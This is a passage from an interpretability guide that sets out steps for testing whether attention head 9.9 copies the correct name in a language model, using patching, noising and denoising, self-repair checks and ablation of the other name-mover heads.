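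2. **Measure the contribution on many prompts.** It should favor whichever name is right. If it favored "Mary" on every prompt, the head would have a constant preference, and its large contribution here would be a coincidence.

3. **Split the contribution by source token.** Most of it should come from the position of "Mary". Wang and colleagues' test of the head's weights also supports copying.

4. **Measure the direct effect with the divisor frozen.** It has to equal the change in the head's own contribution. A mismatch means there is an error in the code.

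5. **Noise and denoise.** Vaidyanathan and colleagues' averages are about 0.3 for noising and 2.6 for denoising. The gap is not the amount of self-repair, which compares the direct and total effects on the clean prompt alone.

6. **Find out which later components respond.** The researcher patches the head again, records how every later contribution changes, and then freezes the ones that changed most. Head 10.7 is the obvious place to start, since it had the steepest response to the name movers in Ahmad and colleagues' tests. If freezing it at its clean value makes the effect of patching 9.9 larger, its response had been offsetting part of the loss.

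7. **Remove the head along with others that do the same job.** Since removing all three name movers barely lowered the logit difference in Wang and colleagues' experiment, the small effect of removing 9.9 is not just a matter of the other two covering for it.

If steps 2 and 3 turn out as expected, the researcher can say that head 9.9 copies the name on these prompts. The denoising result also shows that the head's output can make the model favor "Mary" by about 2.6 logits even on a prompt about other people. The researcher can't say that the model needs the head to choose the right name, because removing it reduces the model's preference for that name by only about 0.3 logits.
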